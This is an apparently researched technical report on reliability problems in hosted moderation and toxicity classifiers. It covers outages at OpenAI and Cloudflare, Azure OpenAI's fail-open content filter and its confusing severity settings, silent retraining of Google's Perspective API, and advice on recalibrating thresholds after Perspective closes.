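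If a product uses the moderation service only to check images made by the same company's generator, an outage of both is mostly harmless. The generator makes no new images while it is down, so the feature stops working but users don't receive unchecked images.

A simultaneous outage is riskier when image generation and moderation each fail only some of the time, which is what "elevated errors" usually means. Suppose each fails on 20% of calls, independently of the other, and the product fails open. Of every 100 image requests, 80 produce an image, and 16 of those images go out unchecked. The product avoids showing unchecked images only if the same requests fail in both services, or if it withholds any image that has no moderation verdict.

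A moderation outage is most dangerous when the content comes from a source other than the moderation provider. For example, a product might use OpenAI to check images generated by another vendor's model or photographs uploaded by users. Those images keep arriving at the same rate while the check is down. The same applies to a chat assistant that runs on one company's language model and uses another company's moderation.

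A product that takes both its model and its guardrail from one provider therefore tends to lose them together, which protects it to some extent. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often services had outages on the same day, using the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. DALL·E had outages on 23 days, and OpenAI's API also had one on 18 of them (78%), though the two outages did not necessarily overlap. The study did not treat the moderation endpoint as a separate service.

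### A fault two companies away

According to OpenAI (2026), the incident of 23 July 2026 began when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system unintentionally extended routine work to additional network devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of the provider's regions. The work removed the routes for that traffic. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depend on then failed or timed out, and OpenAI lists image-moderation requests among those affected.

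OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region about an hour after the errors started. The provider reversed the maintenance change, and the network recovered around 11:20 a.m. Pacific time. Then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks switched on in more regions and dropped traffic there, causing a second wave of errors that lasted until 2:26 p.m.

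The fault passed through two companies, the infrastructure provider and OpenAI, before reaching a deployer's product. The deployer has a relationship with OpenAI but probably none with the infrastructure provider, and may not know which provider it is. During the incident, BTW Media, a news site, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the provider, the cause, the region, the failure rate or the number of customers affected. OpenAI's later account gave the cause but not the other four details.

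The two official records also give different durations for the incident. The status entry, as Pingoru preserved it, opened 52 minutes after the errors began and stayed open for almost 28 hours, because OpenAI resumed its investigation the next morning. OpenAI's later account puts the disruption at under seven hours and does not mention the second day. A deployer deciding which images to recheck would do better to use the longer period.

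OpenAI plans to spread its critical services over more regions and to shift traffic automatically. This should reduce the effect of a regional fault on moderation if OpenAI treats moderation as a critical service. OpenAI does not name the critical services in its published list of improvements.

### Cloudflare's bot scores

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for many sites. One of its products is a classifier that estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). It is not an AI guardrail, because it does not judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. It is relevant because customers write blocking rules around its scores, as deployers do with a hosted guardrail, and because one bad file made it fail in two different ways on 18 November 2025.

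Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem on the day of the failure. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that ran every few minutes to build the classifier's configuration file then began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the classifier uses to make predictions. With the duplicates, it listed more than the 200 that the software could load.

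Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that routes their traffic, to a new one. The oversized file crashed the new version, and requests that relied on the bot classifier returned a server error. The old version returned no errors, but the classifier gave every request a score of zero.

A low bot score marks a request as probably automated, so customers with rules to block bots blocked many real people. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Visitors on the new proxy saw an error page that pointed to Cloudflare's network, while those blocked on the old proxy were stopped by the customer's own rule. A site owner could easily have looked for the fault in that rule.

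A score of zero can block everything or nothing, depending on whether low or high scores signal a problem. Cloudflare's customers block low scores, so the zeros shut people out. AI guardrails generally give harmful content high scores. If a fault made one of them return zero for every message, a product that blocks at 0.5 would let everything through, and its dashboard would show no blocked messages. The same thing happens on a small scale when code replaces a missing severity with 0, as Microsoft's C# example does.

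Cloudflare's email security service also kept running, but it detected spam less accurately because it had lost access to a source of information about the reputation of senders' addresses. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. Its login service, by contrast, refused users it could not authenticate, so they did not reach the application behind it.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Only part of the database had received the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. They eventually restored an earlier copy of the file, much as OpenAI had restored an earlier version of its moderation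 service in 2023. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

The outage also disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco. This complicates the earlier advice of Chu and colleagues, who had found no correlation between outages at different AI providers and suggested that users could keep one as a backup for another.

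However, by their own counts, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days (24%) when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had one, compared with about 11% of all days in ChatGPT's record. Seven days is a small number, and some overlap would occur anyway because both services fail more often on weekdays. A second provider is still useful against faults inside the first, but less so when both providers' traffic passes through the same network company.

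### What status pages leave out

OpenAI now warns in its status notices that availability figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. The notices do not give error rates per customer. During the launch of omni-moderation, whether the check worked at all apparently depended on the type of access key, and a combined figure would not show this.

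The arithmetic behind these figures can also make an incident look smaller. Chu and colleagues report that OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute of major outage. Writing T_M for the minutes of major outage and T_P for the minutes of partial outage, the scaled total is:

T_S = T_M + 0.3 × T_P

The November 2025 incident lasted 2,180 minutes, all classed as partial, so T_S is 654 minutes. If OpenAI still used this method, the incident alone would have reduced the moderation service's availability for the month to 98.5%. A deployer whose calls failed throughout the incident would have had 95.0% availability, and one that lost 5% of its calls during it would have had about 99.7%. The discount is reasonable as an average, but deployers can't learn from it what happened to their own traffic.

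Only 6.15% of the incident reports in the same study had a post-mortem explaining what went wrong. OpenAI did slightly better, with 29 out of 365. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) compare reports from operators and users of cloud services and note that operators rarely publish every failure. User reports also have gaps. When the code-hosting site GitHub failed in July 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 UTC, but users reported nothing until their working day began.

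Archives of status pages have the same gaps and can add others. Pingoru's summary of the April 2026 moderation incident gives 17:57 as both the start and the end, but the updates copied below the summary begin at 16:44. Pingoru also calculates that OpenAI had at least one incident open for 54% of the hours in June 2026. Most of that time came from two long incidents in the version of OpenAI's services for US government customers, so the figure is almost no help in judging the moderation service. A fault like the one in September 2023 would not lower any availability figure based on failed calls, because each wrong score arrived in a successful reply.

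## Microsoft's Azure content filter: unchecked replies and unannounced changes

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, has a built-in content filter that checks each prompt and answer as part of the same request, so deployers don't need to call a separate moderation service. If the filter fails, Azure still returns the model's answer, unchecked and with the usual success code. Customers have also reported that the filter began to treat the same text differently when they had changed nothing, although their evidence does not show why.

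### How the filter decides

The filter uses the classifiers of Azure AI Content Safety, which rate text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high. In Microsoft's examples for violence, "You are the bomb!" is safe, a claim that physical punishment does children no harm is low, and a plan to blow up a hospital is high.

By default, the filter blocks content of medium or high severity in all four categories and allows content of low severity, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Deployers can change the level for each category, separately for prompts and answers. A crime fiction publisher, for example, might allow medium-severity violence in answers but keep the default for prompts. Deployers need Microsoft's approval to turn a category off.

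Microsoft calls a set of these settings a policy or, more recently, a guardrail. A deployer attaches one to a model and can override it for a single request by naming another in a header. If no policy of that name exists, Azure returns an error. If the request includes an image, however, Azure ignores the header and applies the default policy, so a deployer who relies on the header for stricter filtering doesn't get it for requests with images.

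Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how each outcome appears to the deployer's code:

| HTTP status | In the reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Error code "content_filter" | The filter blocked the prompt |
| 200 | Finish reason "content_filter" | The filter blocked the answer or cut it short |
| 200 | Finish reason "stop" or "length" | The answer passed |
| 200 | Finish reason "stop" or "length", and an error object | The filter did not check the answer |

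Three of the four outcomes return status 200, the standard HTTP code for a successful request, and the last two differ only in the error object.

### Answers that skip the check

Azure's filter fails open. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", in the wording of Microsoft's overview as of April 2026. A shortened reply looks like this:

```
"choices": [{
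  "text": "(the model's answer)",
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "content_filter_results": {
    "error": {
      "code": "content_filter_error",
      "message": "The contents are not filtered"
    }
  }
}]
```

The answer is in its usual place, with the finish reason for a normal ending, so a product that displays the text whenever the call succeeds will display this text too.

The overview does not give the time limit or how often the filter exceeds it. Microsoft says the filter normally adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it checks content. Heavy load could presumably leave some answers unchecked even when no part of the service is down. If that happened to one answer in 1,000, a product that gives a million answers a month would show 1,000 unchecked ones. A monitor that counts failed calls, like the one in the Microsoft study by Chen and colleagues, would not detect any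 of them.

Returning unchecked answers when the filter fails is defensible because most answers are harmless, the models have some training to refuse harmful requests, and withholding answers during a filter outage could stop every product on Azure OpenAI at once. But the overview mentions no setting that makes Azure withhold unchecked answers, so a deployer who wants this has to build it into the product.

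The rule also has to check the right field. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* showed the error in the field "content_filter_result". By April 2026, the documented name was the plural "content_filter_results". The 2024 page already used the plural name for ordinary results, so Microsoft may have been correcting its documentation rather than changing the service.

A real reply from January 2025 contained both fields. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) described adding a blocklist for a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, which OpenAI's model had failed to recognise as sensitive. The blocklist caught the term in prompts, but when the model used it in an answer, the answer came through with the error object in the singular field and nothing in the plural one. Code that follows Microsoft's current advice to look for an error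 in the plural field would have missed it.

The answer was harmless because the model wrongly explained the term as clapping. But the reply contained no results for any check on the answer, including the blocklist. The prompt had a full set of results, so the checks on an answer can fail while those on the prompt work. The thread's title suggests that the error persisted, and nobody who replied established a cause.

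Code is safer when it looks for evidence that the check ran. In Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, a checked answer comes with a severity and a true-or-false "filtered" value for each of the four categories. A deployer can count an answer as checked only if all four categories are present and neither field contains an error. An empty field then counts as a failed check, and the product can retry, withhold the answer or send the text to Azure AI Content Safety separately.

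This rule works only if the deployer's version of the API returns those values. Some examples in Microsoft's overview use an older format, in which an answer that passes has no filter results. Under the stricter rule, all those answers would look unchecked.

Any such rule can take effect too late when answers are streamed. By default, Azure checks each part of a streamed answer before releasing it. In 2024 Microsoft gave all customers the option of an asynchronous filter, which releases text immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft warned in *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters in Azure OpenAI Service* that users might see harmful passages before the filter flagged them.

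The filter can also fail to operate when a request goes through an agent, a program that uses a model and can call tools. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported attaching a filter to a GPT-4.1 model and using the model through an agent. Klymok tried to trigger every filter category, but the agent answered normally each time. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that the filter worked when called directly, and that the older "classic" agent service might not be enforcing it.

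Microsoft states in its June 2026 documentation for the newer agent service that an agent's own guardrail completely overrides the model's, and that an agent without one inherits the model's. A strict filter on the model therefore doesn't protect users if the agent has a lax one. Deployers should test the filter through the same route their users' messages take.

### Two meanings of "high"

A working filter can still block the wrong content if the deployer misunderstands its settings. In September 2025, "high" apparently had opposite meanings in Microsoft's documentation and in its portal, the website where deployers configure the filter. *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* (Kumar, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, reported the conflict.

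In the documentation, the setting was a threshold, so a higher one blocked less. In the portal, it seems to have been the strength of the blocking, so a higher one blocked more. The two readings give these results:

| Setting | Blocked if it is a threshold | Blocked if it is a strength |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High severity only |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high severity |
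| High | High severity only | Low, medium and high severity |

The default, medium, gives the same result under both readings, so the confusion affects only deployers who change the default. Someone who chose "high" in the portal to let more content through would have got the strictest filter.

Kumar's team had spent four hours with Azure support because the filter was blocking their content. Support recommended the "high" setting, believing it would allow more severe material. Kumar tried it, found the filter blocked more, and went back to "low". This is one customer's test, without counts or sample texts, but it is fairly good evidence because Kumar changed one setting and the result changed as the portal indicated.

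Kumar also believed that Microsoft had recently changed how the setting worked. Nobody from Microsoft confirmed in the thread that it had changed, or which reading was right. Kumar did not say whether filters that deployers had already configured kept their old behaviour, which would matter a great deal if Microsoft did reverse the setting.

In June 2026 Microsoft's documentation still mixed the two meanings. One table describes the "low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, which is the strictest possible rule, but labels it "Least restrictive". It describes "high" as flagging only the most severe content, but labels it "Most restrictive". The descriptions make sense if the setting is a severity threshold, whereas the labels make sense if it is the strength of the filter. Microsoft's configuration advice is also confusing, because it tells deployers to start with a restrictive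 filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds".

A deployer can find out which meaning applies by testing one mildly harmful sentence, such as Microsoft's own example about physical punishment. The deployer first confirms from the reply that the classifier rates the sentence low. If the filter then blocks the sentence at "high" and allows it at "low", the setting is the filter's strength. New settings take effect immediately, so this test is best run on a model that isn't serving users.

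### The same text, a different result

Two other customers reported that the filter had become more lenient towards text it used to block, although they hadn't changed their settings. The first was a company using GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports into structured data. In July 2025 the filter began to block one of its prompts for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time, probably because the report described injuries. When the developer tried the same prompt again a few weeks later, it went through consistently. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, asked whether Microsoft had updated the classifier and where to find a record of such changes.

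The 60% is odd because a classifier that always gives the same score to the same text would block an identical prompt either every time or never. Azure may have been running two versions of the classifier at once, or the prompt may have been so close to the threshold that tiny numerical differences decided the result. The filter may also have been blocking the model's answers, which can vary even when the prompt does not.

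Donoher did not report how many calls went through in August, but a few would be enough to show a change. If the filter had still been blocking 60% of calls independently, the chance of five in a row getting through would have been about 1% (0.4⁵). The bigger weakness is that Donoher judged the later calls by their status of 200. That status means Azure did not reject the prompt, but Azure also returns it when it blocks the answer or leaves it unchecked.

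A volunteer moderator replied that the filter has no public changelog, and that Microsoft can adjust the classifiers without changing the API version and does not always announce updates individually. This matches the customer's experience, but the volunteer was not speaking for Microsoft, so the reply doesn't officially confirm that Microsoft made a change that summer.

Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported a change in the filter's ratings on behalf of a team at the electronics company LG that used GPT-4.1 mini. The filter had been blocking two Korean prompts as high-severity violence. One asked whether there was any recent IT news, and the other asked for news about the situation in Yemen. By late January 2026, the filter rated both as low severity and let them through.

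Under Microsoft's definitions, high-severity violence means material such as terrorist propaganda, so neither prompt should have received that rating. Even "low" seems wrong for a question about technology news. The use of Korean may partly explain the ratings, because Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on eight other languages and warns that quality may vary outside them.

Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the model, whether the change was intentional, and how LG could keep its filtering consistent. A week later, a moderator on Microsoft's external staff posted a summary of the closed case. Support had provided filter settings that blocked the "sensitive prompts", tested the customer's code and answered questions about two default policies, Default and DefaultV2. The customer accepted this as a resolution. It is unclear from the summary whether the classifier had changed.

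As Microsoft documents them, the settings can't explain the drop from high to low severity that Lee described. They determine which severities the filter blocks, so a new setting could let a high-severity prompt through but wouldn't change its rating, which the classifier assigns. A policy change could explain the drop only if Default and DefaultV2 use different classifiers and LG's model had moved from one policy to the other. The public thread doesn't include support's answers about those policies.

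### A better classifier or a weaker one?

Lee also asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. Reports like these can't settle that. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of 100 harmless prompts and 90 of 100 harmful ones. An update that improves the classifier might cut the blocked harmless prompts to 5 and still block 90 harmful ones. An update that lowers every score might also cut the blocked harmless prompts to 5, but block only 60 harmful ones. A deployer who looks only at the harmless prompts would see the same drop in either case.

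The same point can be put in terms of odds. Seeing a harmless prompt get through multiplies the odds that the classifier is better, as opposed to weaker, by

P(it gets through, given a better classifier) / P(it gets through, given a weaker one)

If both kinds of update are equally likely to let the prompt through, this ratio is 1 and the observation does not change the odds. To tell which kind occurred, a deployer also needs harmful prompts and the filter's verdicts on them from before the change. Neither Donoher nor Lee published such data.

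The way these reports arise makes the problem worse, because deployers investigate prompts that the filter has wrongly blocked, and any later change can only let those prompts through. Harmful text that starts getting through produces no error message, and the person who typed it is unlikely to complain. Public reports will therefore include many harmless prompts that the filter stopped blocking and few harmful ones, whichever kind of update Microsoft has made.

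A deployer who saves the filter's full results can narrow down the cause. If the severity of an identical text has changed, the cause is probably the classifier. If the severity is the same but the "filtered" value has changed, the cause is probably a threshold or a policy. An error object or an empty result means the filter did not run. Lee had the severities, so he could point to the classifier. Donoher reports only blocks and status codes, which fit all three explanations.

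### What Microsoft announces

Microsoft does announce some changes to its classifiers. *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* records that in March 2024 the company updated its detector for jailbreak attempts and renamed it Prompt Shields. At its 2024 Build conference, Microsoft said that version 2.0 of its detector for copyrighted text was coming "soon", but gave no date. The new version would also catch attempts to disguise a passage with repeated characters or extra spaces. Neither announcement concerns the classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

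Microsoft also gives notice when it retires versions of an API. In October 2024, it announced that it would end support for all but three versions of the Content Safety API. It gave the effective date as 28 January 2024, nine months before the notice, and presumably meant 2025. An API version mainly fixes the format of requests and replies. The volunteer who answered Donoher said that Microsoft can retune a classifier without changing the API version. If that is right, a deployer who keeps to one version can still receive a silent update.

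DefaultV2 is the name of a policy, not a version of the filter. Microsoft assigns the policy to models by default, and deployers can't edit it, but Microsoft provides a template for building a custom policy on top of it. The template has fields for each category's threshold, whether the category is on, and whether it blocks content or only reports it. It has no field for the classifier's version, though the companion template for setting up the language model requires a model version. A deployer who uses both can therefore specify the model version but not the version of the classifier that checks its answers.

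The volunteer suggested running side-by-side tests with the header that selects a policy for a single request. This is useful for comparing two sets of thresholds, but the header selects settings, and Microsoft does not describe any way to use it to request an earlier version of the classifier. Microsoft recommends that deployers measure a guardrail's performance again after updating it. A deployer who measures only then will miss any change Microsoft makes between those updates.

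## Google's Perspective API: silent retraining and closure

Perspective is a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. There is much more evidence that it changed than there is for Azure's filter, where the customers who suspected a change had one or two prompts each. Researchers published Perspective's scores for 100,000 texts in 2020, and another team rescored the same texts in 2023. By then, the number of texts scoring in the top quarter of the scale had fallen by almost four-fifths. Google will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, so any deployer still using it needs a new classifier and new thresholds.

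### A free score for comments

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, launched Perspective in 2017. Perspective's main score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone would call rude can score higher than a veiled threat. Separate scores cover severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity.

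Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used it to sort comments for its moderators and to approve those most likely to pass. Coral, a commenting system that many news sites run, warned people about their wording before they posted. The gaming platform FACEIT used the toxicity score to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator. According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, customers set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

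Researchers came to depend on Perspective too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to test language models, 50 to study online conversation and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 evaluated it as a classifier or compared it with others, and 18 were critiques. Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and didn't require users to prepare the text. Once the main benchmarks used it, other researchers had to use it too to get comparable results.

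### How Jigsaw updated it

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because its early model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. This happened because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in its training data. Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing such words to the training data as harmless examples. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) found that version 1 of the toxicity model performed poorly on text containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed more equally across groups.

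According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), version 6 followed in August 2018. The paper still listed it as the latest version, but noted that Jigsaw no longer made recent updates public.

Perspective's version numbers did not help deployers much, because the API had no equivalent of a snapshot. Every call went to whichever model Jigsaw was running that day, and deployers had no public identifier for it. Jigsaw announced some changes on a mailing list, which Rieder and Skop described as "not very active", but told subscribers that it could not notify them of every update and that scores might change without an announcement.

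### The same texts, scored twice

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) gives the best measurement of drift in a service of this kind. It uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from web pages that researchers use to test whether language models write toxic text. Its creators chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale and split each one into a prompt, for a language model to continue, and the original continuation.

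The published scores dated from before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023, counting prompts that scored above 0.5 as toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts in the paper's table give 46% (10,068 divided by 21,744).

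The results for whole sentences are more useful to a deployer because they show how the effect depends on the threshold. The 2023 counts cover 657 fewer sentences, which makes almost no difference.

| Threshold | At or above it in 2020 | At or above it in 2023 | 2023 as a share of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75,000 | 50,743 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 50,000 | 24,947 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 | 21% |

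Suppose a newspaper hides comments that score 0.75 or more, a threshold within the range that Perspective's customers used. If these sentences were its comments, it would have hidden 25,000 of them in 2020 and about 5,000 in 2023, with the same code and threshold. To keep hiding 25,000, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.5.

The newspaper could also have wrongly concluded that its readers had become less toxic. If it measured the health of its comment section by the share of comments scoring above 0.5, that share would have halved even though the comments had not changed.

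Scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted more than the main toxicity score. Pozzobon and colleagues measured each shift with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average amount scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threats. A deployer that screened only for threats therefore had more recalibrating to do than one that used the main score.

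A real newspaper would probably have seen a smaller fall than the table suggests. The 25,000 sentences were chosen because the old model had scored them above 0.75, so they include its false alarms. A new model with different weaknesses would score many of those sentences lower, even if it were no more lenient on ordinary comments. The measurement is strong evidence that the scores changed, but a deployer can't use the one-fifth figure to predict its own block rate.

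### Fewer flags, but not necessarily a worse classifier

Many of the sentences that stopped scoring as toxic should never have done so. Pozzobon and colleagues listed the prompts whose scores had changed most, including these:

| Prompt | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A description of Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| The opening of a sentence defining arthropods | 0.84 | 0.11 |
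| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| A sentence about tiny plastic balls | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| A complaint containing a respelt obscenity | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| A crude joke about shovelling dog mess in hot weather | 0.29 | 0.80 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the old model would have blocked the first four, and the new one allows them all. The new model also catches the respelt obscenity, which the old one missed. The joke about dog mess is a less clear case, since it is vulgar but attacks nobody.

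The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic, as one would expect if Jigsaw had continued its work on words that the model wrongly treated as abusive. A change of design may also have contributed. Rieder and Skop describe a system that converted whole words into numbers, whereas a 2022 paper presented a new generation of Perspective models that read text character by character, which should make them better at recognising obscenities with altered spellings. Pozzobon and colleagues did not test either explanation.

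However, these are the most extreme cases, and nobody labelled the other 10,000 or so prompts by hand. Some of those prompts may be abusive text that the new model misses. The total number of flags doesn't show whether the classifier improved, for the same reason that Azure's customers couldn't tell a better filter from a weaker one.

### Rankings that moved with the scorer

The retraining also changed which language models looked safest. HELM, a public benchmark, had 37 models continue the same 1,000 prompts and used Perspective to count the toxic continuations. Each model was scored when it was added, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

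Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' published continuations in April 2023. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, though the least toxic models barely moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places although its share stayed at 0.101.

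HELM published its first results only in November 2022, and the scores of its most recently added models did not change. Perspective must therefore have changed at least once after HELM scored its earlier models, so some of the drift since 2020 was recent.

Scores changed more for UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic. For each prompt, its developers had the model write 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. These maximum scores averaged 33.2% in the published results, but 23.6% when Perspective rescored the same text a few months later. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the difference.

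UDDIA's developers had compared their results with older scores for rival techniques, taken from a previous paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with one version of Perspective, UDDIA did worse against its rivals than in the published comparison, which showed that part of its apparent advantage had come from changes in Perspective.

A deployer can make the same mistake with stored scores. The forum software company Discourse publishes a Perspective plugin that can score existing posts and save the results. A moderator who compared posts scored in 2020 with posts scored in 2023 might conclude that the forum had become friendlier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend saving the date with every score. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed control set of texts whenever they add a model.

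### The closure

Jigsaw announced the end of Perspective on its mailing list. On 8 January, the GitHub user qixils copied the message into *Add Perspective API* (2026), a request to add the service to a website that lists products Google has shut down. Deployers therefore had almost a year's notice.

Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it would consider requests for access or a higher quota only until February 2026, and that the service would keep running until 31 December. It offered no direct help with migration, though it mentioned that various tools had drawn on Perspective's capabilities.

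After the February date, existing users with growing traffic could not get a larger quota. If a forum doubled in size over the summer and outgrew its quota, Perspective would presumably have refused the extra calls, months before the service closed. The forum would then have had to either let those comments through unchecked or block them.

Jigsaw attributed the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool, and its own changing mission. Rieder and Skop had asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project. They worried mostly about smaller publishers, who could not build a classifier themselves and had less to offer Google than The New York Times, which had an archive of millions of moderated comments.

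### How Discourse moved its customers

The Discourse plugin can warn members who are about to post something toxic and can flag published posts for moderators. The suggested thresholds in its instructions are about 0.85 for the warning and 0.9 for the flag. Both functions need a response from Perspective, so a forum that leaves the plugin running in January will probably get no warnings or flags.

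In the plugin's support thread, Discourse staff first recommended Triage by Persona, which uses a general language model to judge posts. They said it could do everything the plugin did and could adapt to each community. Staff later wrote that they had been contacting customers who used the plugin and directing them to Workflows, an automation tool that can use inexpensive "Decision models" included in every hosting plan.

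Discourse found a replacement it could include at little cost, which supports Jigsaw's claim that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, at least among forums. But one forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, was not good enough for their community, and another user replied that the model was already several versions out of date. Forums that move to a general model can therefore face the same problems.

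The thread also shows that a deployer can easily miss a closure. One forum owner learned of it only while disabling the plugin for unrelated reasons. Discourse can contact its hosting customers, but someone who runs the software on their own server may have to learn of the shutdown from Jigsaw's mailing list, the support thread or a failed API call.

### Why a threshold of 0.9 doesn't transfer

A language model that only decides whether to flag a post gives no score, so a forum owner cannot reuse the old threshold. The written instructions determine how strict the model is, and changing "flag insults" to "flag serious insults" may have the same effect as raising a threshold. The owner has to test the wording on real posts, because no formula converts a threshold of 0.9 into written instructions.

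If the replacement returns a score, it may not mean the same thing as Perspective's. Lucy Vasserman, an engineer at Jigsaw, told VentureBeat that Perspective's scores "already represent probabilities". Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores match any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that few forums come close to.

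The difference can be large. Let s be Perspective's score for a comment, and suppose that s is an accurate probability on the half-and-half test set. If a share π of the comments on a particular forum are toxic, and the toxic and harmless comments there otherwise resemble those in the test set, the real probability that this comment is toxic is:

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of toxicity of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. A new classifier calibrated for that forum would give such comments an average score of about 0.32. If the owner kept the threshold at 0.9, most previously flagged comments would no longer be flagged.

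Other differences could raise the number of flags. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from its published documentation. It may have given a low score to a long post that turned abusive in the last paragraph, while a replacement that scores the whole post would flag it. Its scores also varied between languages. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A forum with posts in both languages may therefore see many more flags on the Hindi ones after it switches to a classifier that scores the two languages more consistently.

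As with OpenAI's two models, the practical solution is to score a few thousand recent posts with both services while both are running. If Perspective flags 3% of them at 0.9, the owner can start with whichever new threshold also flags 3%. In symbols, where t is the old threshold and t′ the new one:

P(s_new(x) ≥ t′) = P(s_old(x) ≥ t)

This keeps the moderators' workload steady, but the two services may flag different posts. Somebody still has to read a sample of the posts the services disagree on, in each language, before deciding that the new threshold is right. After 31 December, this comparison will require saved scores.

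### An archive of the last scores

Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and released 5.9 million sets of scores. The archive contains each record's number and scores but not its text, which users have to get from the original dataset.

The archive is meant for research, but a deployer that misses the deadline could also use it. It includes nearly two million news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset. A newspaper could run some of these through its new classifier and compare the results with the archived Perspective scores to set a rough starting threshold, though its own readers may write differently.

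Perspective's responses did not include a model version, so the archive has the time of each request but not the version that scored it. If Jigsaw updated the model during those 14 weeks, the archive mixes scores from two versions, and its users may be unable to tell.

RealToxicityPrompts is one of the 77 datasets, so anyone can now compare its scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 to see whether the fall continued. Hartmann and colleagues do not make this comparison.

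### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern a replacement themselves. They set out ten requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version behind every result |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
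| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no single company controls |
| Transparency | Public model weights, training data and labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity worked out with the people affected |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published corrections |
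| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

Reproducibility is the requirement that deals with silent updates. Under it, Jigsaw could still have corrected the scores for "I am a gay man", but would have had to give the corrected model a new version number that users could cite.

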